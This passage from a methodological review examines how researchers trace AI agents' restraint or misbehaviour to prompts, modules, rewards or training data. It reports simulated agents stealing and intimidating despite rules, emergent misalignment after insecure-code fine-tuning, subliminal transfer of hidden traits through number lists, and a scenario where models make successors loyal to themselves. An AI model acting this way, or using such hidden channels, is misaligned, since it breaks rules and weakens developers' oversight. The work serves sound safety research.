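| Low | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Low | Qwen2.5-72B | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

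Mohammadi and Yavari describe the prompt as far less effective than their system and cite the bottom row, which is the only row that clearly supports them. For Gemini with low resources, the rule in the prompt reduced the total by 27.5 taps, compared with 27.8 for the system. With high resources, the rule did better than the system without memory for both models, although Qwen's results varied widely between runs. Agents with the rule also transferred power more often than agents with the system without memory in all six rows. For Qwen with high resources, agents with the rule made 19.4 transfers per run, compared with 1.0 for the others.

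Mohammadi and Yavari argue that the rule produces "transactional morality", in which an agent plans to tap the grid now and atone later. They quote agents reasoning this way, and think guilt that arrives only after the act prevents such planning. This may explain Qwen's 20.8 taps. But an agent that has received the guilt sentence once can plan around the next one, and the agents with the rule did hand over more power afterwards.

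The two conditions also differ in wording as well as timing. The rule addresses "you" and describes what will happen, while the system's sentence uses "I feel" and the name of a hormone to report a present state. Memory adds both a lasting record of the act and more guilt text, so a fair comparison would need a note that records the tap without the guilt.

Mohammadi and Yavari also removed each variable in turn. With low resources, Gemini's agents tapped 33.1 times without the guilt variable and 8.8 times without the satisfaction variable, compared with 8.2 under the full system. So most of the restraint there came from the guilt sentence. They say this pattern holds for both models in all three versions, but Qwen with high resources is an exception. Its agents tapped only 4.3 times with satisfaction alone, compared with 3.6 under the full system and 19.7 with neither.

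Guilt also can't explain most of the restraint in Qwen's best result, the 0.9 taps per run with high resources and memory. An agent receives the guilt sentence only after tapping the grid. If four agents tap 0.9 times between them, on average at least three never tap and so never receive the sentence. Without the system, they would have tapped about five times each. Perhaps the satisfaction sentence kept them at the discussion table, where they could not reach the grid, or the other agents' messages influenced them.

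In the low-resource version, Qwen's agents with memory tapped 3.9 times per run, or about once each. One tap gives an agent enough power to last the game. The guilt text came too late to prevent the first tap, but it seems to have stopped agents from tapping again unnecessarily.

### Text that does not match events

The drop in taps across these comparisons is too large and consistent to be chance. The satisfaction sentence can't explain it for Gemini, and a warning about future guilt isn't enough to explain it for Qwen with low resources. But none of the conditions tests whether the guilt sentence has to follow the agent's own transgression to have this effect.

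The simplest test would be to show the agents the same sentence on every turn from the start. If they tapped just as rarely, the variable's rise and fall would be irrelevant. The shuffled and yoked versions described earlier would test whether the link to the agent's own behaviour matters.

Even if agents tapped much more with such mismatched sentences, that would show little about the variable itself, because it affects the model only through text, and a simple rule that added the guilt sentence for three turns after each tap would produce almost the same text. The impulse to "rectify" can also send the agent away from the grid to apologise at the discussion table, where it can't tap again until it returns. A sentence that sent it there for an unrelated reason might therefore reduce tapping too.

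Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, used mismatched text of this kind, although not about guilt. In each test, a language model had to choose one of six actions, which included two ordinary options, a veto, and deferring the decision. Jia changed one component of the model's input, such as a reason, a memory or a veto, and fixed in advance which action ought to follow. The score for component k is

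$$B_k = P(\text{correct new action} \mid \text{component } k \text{ changed}) - P(\text{action changes} \mid \text{irrelevant cue changed})$$

so a model scores well only if it responds to the right changes and ignores the others.

Removing the reason component lowered the score for reasons by at least 0.964 in each of seven datasets, and removing the veto component lowered the score for vetoes by at least 0.992. These effects are about as large as they could be, but a model can hardly respond to a veto that it never receives. The removals show that the information reaches the decision through the removed component, but not that the model would hold back without being told to.

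Jia then ran stricter comparisons on four open models, across 20 families of tasks and three ways of setting up the agent, for a total of 240 combinations:

| Control condition | Combinations where the intact version was more accurate | Average advantage of the intact version |
|---|---|---|
| State fields removed | 238 | 0.550 |
| Decisive context taken from a different event | 240 | 0.895 |
| Answers drawn from the intact version's usual mix, without the context | 236 | 0.593 |

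The bottom row is a distribution-matched control. It rules out the possibility that the intact version did well only because of its overall balance of answers, such as a habit of vetoing often. Similarly, an agent that taps the grid on 15% of its turns could be choosing those turns at random, so its rate doesn't show what controls the tapping.

The scrambled context is the most relevant control for the guilt experiment. In a smaller test, when the decisive field came from another event, GPT-5.4-mini chose the right action only 0.8% of the time, below the 17% expected from picking one of six actions at random. It scored this low because it did what the wrong field indicated in 95.8% of cases, while Qwen3-max did so in 53.3%. Both models were right every time when they saw only the correct field, but that field contained the action's code, so they only had to follow it.

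Language models may therefore act on a guilt sentence about someone else's transgression. Jia's fields were more explicit than a report of guilt, so the result doesn't predict what would happen in DECIDE-SIM, but it is a good reason to run the mismatched condition.

Jia's work also shows that a lesion can easily remove too little. Removing the target component in the ordinary way reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.041. When Jia removed the decisive information more completely from the input of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.037. Similarly, deleting the guilt sentence from DECIDE-SIM leaves the ethical warning and a running count of transgressions in the agent's input.

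Jia uses "causal" only for the effect of these input changes on the action, and makes no claim about a hidden mechanism or psychological state. In this sense, the method can show that a particular piece of text controls an action. But if an agent's restraint perfectly follows a written veto, that restraint clearly comes from its instructions.

### Removing a built-in conscience

Some designers give agents separate modules for emotion and morality. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds. Twelve were divided between two families and six had no family. The agents proposed how to divide up work, produced goods and shared them. Each agent used an affect module to interpret the others' behaviour, an ethics module to turn that interpretation into approval, condemnation or a wish to repair the relationship,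 and then an identity module to update how close it felt to each of the others.

Ji and colleagues asked whether obligation could come to weaken with social distance, as the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, without rules specific to that culture. They report that it did, and they removed the modules to see whether the pattern depended on them.

Removing the affect module eliminated the statistical link between affect and identity but left the link between ethics and identity, and removing the ethics module reportedly did the reverse. Half of this apparent double dissociation is true by definition, because a removed module can't influence anything. The other half is informative, but the remaining link often didn't survive intact. With DeepSeek-V3, removing the ethics module reduced the affect coefficient from 0.748 to 0.170, which was no longer statistically significant.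 With Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, removing the affect module reduced the ethics coefficient from 0.186 to 0.061.

Ji and colleagues also removed both modules together, along with the identity module. With DeepSeek-V3, agents still specialised in particular kinds of work, scoring 0.979 compared with 0.971 for the full system. Proposals between the two families fell from 6.9% of the total to 0.7%, and agents adopted one another's proposals far less often. The GPT-4o-mini results match DeepSeek-V3's to the last decimal place on all these measures. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results by chance, so one set may be a copying error and shouldn't count as a replication.

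The fall in proposals between families, from 6.9% to 0.7%, is also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues read it as a breakdown because agents directed more proposals at themselves. But they had cited the low figure of 6.9% as evidence that cooperation weakens with social distance, so a further fall might seem to strengthen that pattern.

The removals show that some features of the village depend on the modules, but they aren't evidence that the agents developed an ethical sense, because the designers built in the ethical assessments. The joint removal also took out the identity module, so it doesn't isolate the effects of affect and ethics. A sham module that required an equally long assessment of something irrelevant, such as the weather, would show how much of the change came from losing a step of reasoning.

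The most useful result for the question of origin is that specialisation survived without the modules. It must therefore have come from the language model, the remaining decision procedure or the rules of the village. Ji and colleagues accept this and call specialisation largely native to the language models.

### Morality by assignment

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoid confusing the two sources of restraint by stating which part of the behaviour they put in. Their simulation begins with eight hunter-gatherers, two of each moral type. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their family, reciprocal agents about those who share their concern for others, and universal agents about everyone. The prompt assigns the type, children inherit it from their parents, and a reflection step checks that each planned action fits it. Zhou and colleagues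 describe the individual behaviour as instruction-following and study which types survive.

The agents followed their instructions fairly well. A separate model, GPT-5, identified agents' types from their behaviour with 89% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. When Zhou and colleagues removed the memory, planning and reflection modules, accuracy was still 67%. In this simulation, an agent that doesn't rob its neighbours is following its instructions.

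In the baseline setting, agents can see one another's types. Zhou and colleagues switched this off in one condition, so that agents had to infer types from behaviour. They counted the runs in which each type was still alive after 80 steps:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types visible (baseline) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
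| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal agents do best when it is difficult to judge others, because they help everyone and so can't misjudge anyone. Universal agents survived in all four hidden runs, which fits this conclusion, but a shuffle test shows that this is weak evidence. They survived in eight of the 12 baseline and hidden runs. If we pick four of the 12 at random and call them "hidden", universal agents survive in all four in 70 of the 495 possible selections, which gives p = 0.14. Kin-focused agents survived in six of eight runs without scarcity and none of four with it. The same kind of test gives p = 0.03 for that drop, but it is one of many possible comparisons.

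Zhou and colleagues also cite the setting with less communication as evidence that costly judgement favours universal agents. But reciprocal agents survived in more runs there, three compared with two.

Hiding the types removes information from the environment but doesn't change any agent's morality. This can show whether a moral type survives only when others recognise it. To find out whether any of the restraint came from the model itself, one would also need agents with no assigned type.

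The company Emergence AI took the opposite approach in a set of simulated towns, which Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, described for Euronews. There were five worlds of ten agents each. Four of them used a single model and the fifth a mixture. All the agents had the same rules against theft, arson, violence, deception and hoarding, and had to earn energy to stay alive. The worlds ran for just over two weeks, and the results seemed to reveal the character of each model:

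| World | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | All agents survived |
| ChatGPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 | 183 in four days | All died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Over 680 in 15 days | Crime still rising at the end |
| Mixed | 352 | Crime levelled off after seven deaths |

If each model is run in only one world, we can't tell whether a difference between models comes from their character or from luck in that run. In the moral-evolution simulation, kin-focused agents died out in two of eight runs of the same baseline, which shows how much luck can matter. The ten agents in a town don't count as ten independent tests either, because one early theft can affect how all of them behave.

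The totals also depend on how long the agents lived and how much they did. Grok's world had about 46 crimes per day and Gemini's about 45, although their totals were very different. ChatGPT-5 Mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive, so their low total may reflect inactivity.

Because every world had the same rules, we can't tell from the towns how the models would behave without them. Claude's record might reflect closer attention to instructions, values acquired in training, or a stable start that left little reason to steal. Testing the models in a world without the rules, or with the rules reversed for some harmless act, would help separate obedience from a dislike of harm.

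The mixed world is the closest thing to a comparison. Claude's agents contributed to the crime there, although they had committed none in their own town. Emergence AI calls this "normative drift" and suggests that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. If the result holds up in repeated runs, Claude's restraint in the first town depended at least partly on its surroundings.

### Restraint that the surroundings enforce

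An agent can also seem restrained because its environment stops it from doing wrong. In DECIDE-SIM, an agent running Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B chose to tap the grid on turn 8 but was in the wrong place, so the action failed. Mohammadi and Yavari class this model as "ethical" and describe the episode as an internal struggle that did not lead to a violation. But the agent had already chosen to tap the grid, and only the rules about location stopped it.

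In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tried to separate what an agent contributes from what its surroundings contribute. They built a simulated mining settlement in which a central record, the ledger, checks every attempted action against the state of the world and accepts or refuses it. They changed the settlement's institutions while keeping the agents' minds fixed, and changed the minds while keeping enforcement fixed.

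Marsden and colleagues kept the agents' minds fixed and studied a tribunal that decides why parts of the mine have collapsed. Saboteurs cut the supports at night, and the tribunal sometimes blames an innocent agent. One rule makes each warning about a mine face include the reading it replaced, so that the tribunal can recognise a sudden change and examine the face closely. They compared the tribunal with and without this rule on 107 cases of real sabotage. With the rule, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75, while 28 cases stayed unexplained in both versions. The rule made the tribunal much less likely to blame innocent agents without making any of its members fairer or more cautious.

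Enforcement was held fixed while the agents' minds were damaged, shut down in the middle of tasks, all replaced with a language model, and fed false testimony. Five properties survived every change. The settlement kept a single accepted history, it refused invalid actions with a stated reason, agents could recover their duties from the record after a restart, and the ledger rejected both duplicate work and false claims of completion.

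The agents' own behaviour changed a lot. Removing the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs increased the average number of stored beliefs from 817 to 44,021 and cut accepted actions from 16.7 to 5.7 per run. In another test, an agent acquired the false belief that a load of ore still needed moving. It tried to move the ore more than 800 times in each of three runs, and the ledger rejected every attempt.

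Counting only accepted violations would give that agent a perfect score, although it showed no restraint. Attempted and accepted violations therefore need separate counts. If invalid attempts become more common when the mind changes but none succeeds, enforcement explains why the settlement has no accepted violations. If the attempts stop, the new mind has contributed to the restraint, though its prompt may be the reason.

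Not all five properties were really tested. The language model made 2,581 claims to have finished a duty and all of them were true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they never varied minds and enforcement together and that no capable agent was looking for a way round the rules.

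## Can changing the training show where a behaviour came from?

Ablating a finished agent or shuffling the signals that reach it can show what its restraint depends on, but not where the restraint came from. To find the origin, a researcher has to train new agents and change something about the training.

| Change to the training | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the labels | The examples and the mix of labels | The match between each example and its label |
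| Assign rewards at random | The model, the problems and the training method | The link between reward and the quality of an answer |
| Use matched data without the key feature | The topic, format and amount of data | The feature that supposedly causes the behaviour |
| Filter the pretraining text | The architecture, the amount of text and all later training | Text that already displays the behaviour |
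| Train without human language | The task and its reward | Any chance of inheriting the behaviour from human text |

If a system trained without some ingredient still develops the behaviour, that ingredient wasn't necessary. Vera's random labels were a control of this kind, as were Wu and Xiao's signalling agents, which never saw human text. Research on large language models has mostly used random rewards, matched data and filtering.

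### Rewards that carry no information

After pretraining, developers often train a language model in mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the model's scores then rise, it seems to have learned from the feedback.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by making the feedback worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began with 49.4% accuracy on a set of 500 problems called MATH-500:

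| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

It seems impossible for a coin toss to teach anything. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

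$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

R is an answer's reward, and R̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes an answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. With random rewards, A averages zero for every answer, so these changes ought to cancel out.

The random pushes don't quite cancel because of a safeguard called clipping. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction during an update, clipping blocks any push that would move it further and allows only pushes back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a fraction of 0.2. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. It can still fall below its lower limit, where clipping allows only upward pushes, so the only systematic push is upwards. A token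 that starts at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and mostly stays between them, where random pushes do cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to do. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

Random rewards eventually raised the share of the model's answers containing Python code from 65% to 95.6%, even though the model could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the shift towards code would have added about 10 points, or nearly half the gain. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same sentence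 cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which never used code on its own, from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code can't fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded particular wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. The two kinds of training may have improved the scores in different ways, so we can't subtract 21.4 from 29.1 and conclude that only 7.7 points came from genuine feedback.

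The control group, trained with random rewards, also improved, so the model must already have been able to do much of what it seemed to learn. Someone who had run only the version with correct rewards would have credited the feedback with the whole gain. The same control could test a claim about restraint. If agents trained to survive begin to avoid the grid, training a second group with random rewards would show whether almost any further training brings out restraint that the model had inherited.

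A control group that fails to improve is harder to interpret. Random and wrong rewards did little for most of the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, and made some of them worse. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards raised a partly trained OLMo-2 model's score on maths problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the model trained on random tokens instead of problems. Those tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the result was very different without it. A model can therefore have an ability that one random-reward experiment fails to bring out.

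### Skill or memory?

The ability that random rewards brought out in Qwen may have been memory of the test. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word.

Shao and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On problems from a 2024 competition, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised them by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, training without correct rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

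For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. This doesn't fully rule out the possibility that Qwen gains from random rewards because it is good at mathematics, though Wu and colleagues say it does. Their account of clipping predicts no gain wherever the model is unsure of its next token, as it is in ten-step arithmetic. Its confidence on familiar problems could come from skill as well as from memory.

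Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the dialogue format used in testing lowered the untrained model's scores, so training partly accustomed the model to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least outperform the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause of the gains from random rewards as an open question. It reports an objection that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards help some models outside the Qwen family. But skill and memory both come from earlier training, so if either explains the gains, the random rewards taught the model little. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine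 capability improvements".

### A preference hidden in numbers

Random rewards can reveal an ability that was already in the model. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, and overlook something that the training data put in. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a way for this to happen, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure and repeat it:

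1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", usually another copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats far more often than before because of the teacher's prompt. The filter removed every visible mention of cats from the training data but did not remove the prompt's influence. Someone who examined only the student and its training data might therefore conclude that the student had developed the preference by itself.

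Using a student built from a different original model tests whether the numbers contain a message any model could pick up. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the trait doesn't pass in that case. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A prompt about cats acts like a steering vector, which changes the teacher's output partly through its meaning and partly through quirks of that particular model. The numbers carry only the effects of the quirks, which a different model doesn't share. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered questions on a wide range of subjects.

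Shuffling can help show what carries the trait. Rearranging the numbers within each list destroys their order but doesn't change how often each one occurs, so a trait that survives can't depend on the order. Another control removes individual tokens from the training signal. Nief and colleagues describe an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when training ignored the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions.

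The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices B and A are narrow, and their width r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. The constant α sets the size of the change. The preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change.

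The preference also depended on the system prompt, a short text placed before the user's question. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned wolves after students had trained at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher:

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no system prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
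| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

Each column shows why a single "before" figure isn't enough. The test prompt probably accounts for most of the 19.9%, because students tested as ChatGPT scored almost the same after training with no system prompt. Compared only with the model's original rate, which Nief and colleagues give as 8.9%, the 19.9% looks like a transferred preference. A better control is a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a trait's frequency changes even then, by an amount related to how common it was at the start.

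Nief and colleagues' description of subliminal learning as an artifact of LoRA is probably too narrow. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) agree that it is usually absent when all the weights can change freely, but they produced it without LoRA by penalising large changes. The choice of model also matters. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complicated belief such as "AI is superior to humans". We therefore can't assume that a disposition as complex as restraint would transfer through training on numbers. But when a student trains on another model's output, searching that output for suspicious words can't establish that nothing was put in. The source may be several models back, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait which reached the first student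 in a chain faded only slowly in later ones.

### The same insecure code, requested for teaching

Training data can also change behaviour far beyond its apparent subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

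They used two control datasets. One had secure code, to test whether training on any code would have this effect. In the other, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security. This kept the flaws but removed the suggestion that the assistant was deceiving anyone. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither dataset made the models misaligned. This suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, not the code itself.

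In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this control group could also be misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version behaved well in the original test, but it showed significant misalignment when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. The reframing had restricted the misalignment to certain contexts without preventing it.

Diluting harmful data with harmless data can also hide misalignment from a standard test. GPT-4o trained on 80% ordinary recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the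 standard test, but 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answers as Python strings. If a control model seems to lack a behaviour, researchers need to test it in conditions that resemble its training.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared training sets that had the same requests but different answers. They wrote requests for advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. The result was similar in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the wrong answers were not simply undoing that training.

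Wang and colleagues also rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it examples. The model still became misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. They suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. They found internal features that resemble misaligned characters, and strengthening one "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned.

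In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features by searching a million web documents for text linked to them. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. So the wrong answers probably triggered the misalignment, and its content was probably inherited. But finding related documents doesn't show that the features came from them. Testing that would require training a model without such stories.

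### Changing the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They suspected that a language model learns how an AI is supposed to behave from the many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text.

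One model trained on data without text that mentioned AI or that described other intelligent non-human beings negatively. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text, and repeats of other documents replaced it to keep the total the same. Two other models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which an AI faced with a tempting choice acted either well or badly.

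They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
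|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The bottom two rows are the best-controlled comparison, because both models were trained on similar amounts of artificial text on the same subjects and only the AI's choice differed. The gap in the textbook column shows that the model had not just memorised the right answers to particular scenarios. Even so, the results are weak evidence that text about bad AIs makes models worse. Random guessing would score 50%, and the added documents raised the rate by only six points and had no effect on the textbook scenarios.

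The filtered model is stronger evidence that ordinary text about AI contributes to misaligned choices. But the filter also removed much harmless material and caused other text to be repeated in training. A sham filter that removed 9.3% of the documents at random would show how much these changes mattered. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so chance differences between runs could also explain the smaller gaps.

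All four models then had the same training in safety and helpfulness. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose pretraining text included well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model whose pretraining text included badly behaved AIs also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Pretraining text can therefore have opposite effects on the base model and the finished model.

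The artificial documents are closer to injection than to inheritance, because researchers wrote them to produce this behaviour. After pretraining, only a record of the training text could show whether the behaviour was injected or inherited. The same kind of filtering could test whether the emotion vectors in Claude came from human descriptions of emotion, though this would mean removing far more than 9.3% of the text.

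### A system kept from human talk of consciousness

A language model that talks about its inner life may be repeating what people have written about theirs. In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner therefore propose an even more ambitious removal, "boxing in" an AI by denying it access to the internet and to knowledge about consciousness and neuroscience. Examiners would then test whether it could understand ideas that seem to depend on having experiences.

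Schneider, in *Artificial You*, gives reincarnation as an example. People who don't believe in it can still roughly understand the idea of a mind returning. Other questions concern souls, ghosts and swapping bodies. According to Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, the reasoning is that an AI that grasps such ideas without having learned them from people must be drawing on its own conscious experience. Schneider and Turner treat a pass as sufficient evidence of consciousness, but a failure would prove little because a conscious system might lack the concepts or the words.

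Building such a system would be very difficult. People take minds for granted almost everywhere in their writing, in sentences such as "she dreamed of her mother" or "he pretended not to notice", so filtering out the word "consciousness" wouldn't be enough. Removing every such sentence would leave very little ordinary language to learn from. Wu and Xiao's agents avoided this problem by having no human text, but an examiner couldn't ask them about reincarnation. Schneider and Turner also respond to the worry that a superintelligent AI might escape from its box, saying that they don't expect superintelligence within a decade and that the box only needs to last as long as the test.

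Even a perfect filter wouldn't rule out inference. An AI might know that engineers can copy a program to another computer and run it again after a shutdown, and from that it could work out something very like swapping bodies or reincarnation, whether or not it had ever experienced anything. The critics in Nautilus raise the related objection that people who readily accept that an AI is conscious don't need the test, and people who distrust what an AI says about itself have reason to distrust its answers here too.

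The test could be more informative with a second system, trained on the same filtered text but without the feature that supposedly makes the first one conscious. If both systems understood reincarnation equally well, the text and ordinary inference would be enough to explain their answers. If only the first understood it, the feature would be part of the explanation, though it might help the system reason without giving it experience.

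## What should an experiment contain if it is to settle such a claim?

Suppose a research team says that its agent leaves the forbidden grid alone because of a guilt variable, and that the agent learned this response in training. The hypothetical team further trained an open language model in a simulation like DECIDE-SIM, where four copies of the agent make 13 decisions each, or 52 per run. Each time an agent tapped the grid, the program added a sentence reporting guilt to its input. The team rewarded only survival. But agents that often tapped the grid lost access to the shared battery for a few turns, so restraint could help them survive even though the team didn't reward it directly.

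### Four explanations and seven conditions

The guilt sentence may work as an instruction, so any wording that told the agent to stop and make amends would work equally well. Its emotional tone may make the model act like a remorseful character whenever the sentence appears. Or it may work only when it follows the agent's own tap, either because the original model had learned from human text that guilt follows wrongdoing or because the agent learned that response in the team's training.

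The table shows whether each explanation predicts few or many taps per run. The bottom row instead shows the effect of switching the guilt text on.

| Condition | Wording | Emotional tone | Coupling to own acts | Formed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact system | Few | Few | Few | Few |
| Guilt text replayed from another run | Few | Few | Many | Many |
| Guilt text on every turn | Few | Few | Many | Many |
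| Guilt variable removed | Many | Many | Many | Many |
| Irrelevant variable removed | Few | Few | Few | Few |
| Moral rule in the prompt, no guilt variable | Few | Many | Many | Many |
| Agent trained without guilt text, tested with it | Fewer taps | Fewer taps | Fewer taps | No effect |

The experiment has to start by removing the guilt variable, although this doesn't separate any of the explanations. If the agents still tap rarely without it, all four explanations are wrong, and the restraint comes from the rest of the prompt or from the agents' other training. The sham ablation removes an irrelevant variable, such as a temperature reading that also prints an occasional sentence. If that raises taps too, the agents may be reacting to any change in their input.

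Replayed and constant guilt text both separate the effects of wording and tone from those of coupling and training. Replay is the cleaner test, because constant text appears on every turn, including after the agent's own taps. Constant text is still useful because it exposes the agent to more guilt text. If tone is what matters, constant text should reduce taps at least as much as replayed text does.

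Only the moral rule separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of its tone. It has to give the same instruction as the guilt text in flat language, for example that an agent which taps the grid should stop and make amends. Mohammadi and Yavari could not separate the two effects because their prompt-only condition contained both moral and emotional directives. The rule's position also matters. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting a coding agent to verify its answers had little effect on whether it did so, while giving it a verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. A moral rule at the top of a long prompt might fail simply because the agent gives it little attention. The team should therefore print the rule on every turn, where the constant guilt text would appear, so that the two conditions differ only in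 tone.

Without the training condition, the experiment can't separate the effects of coupling and training, since their columns are identical in the first six rows. The agent trained without guilt text makes it possible to separate them, but the team has to test it with the text both on and off. It may have learned restraint from losing access to the battery, in which case it would tap rarely either way. The place for the guilt text should stay empty during this agent's training. If the team filled it with neutral sentences, the agent might learn to ignore whatever appears there, as Wu and Xiao's yoked agents did with their feedback line.

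The table also assumes that an agent trained with the guilt text would learn to respond only after its own taps. If it instead learned to respond to guilt text at any time, the training column would match the tone column in the first six rows, and again only the bottom row would separate them.

### How many runs?

Wiedmann and colleagues ran agents in 432 configurations on each of four scientific tasks. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, so one run per condition would provide very little evidence about the condition's effect.

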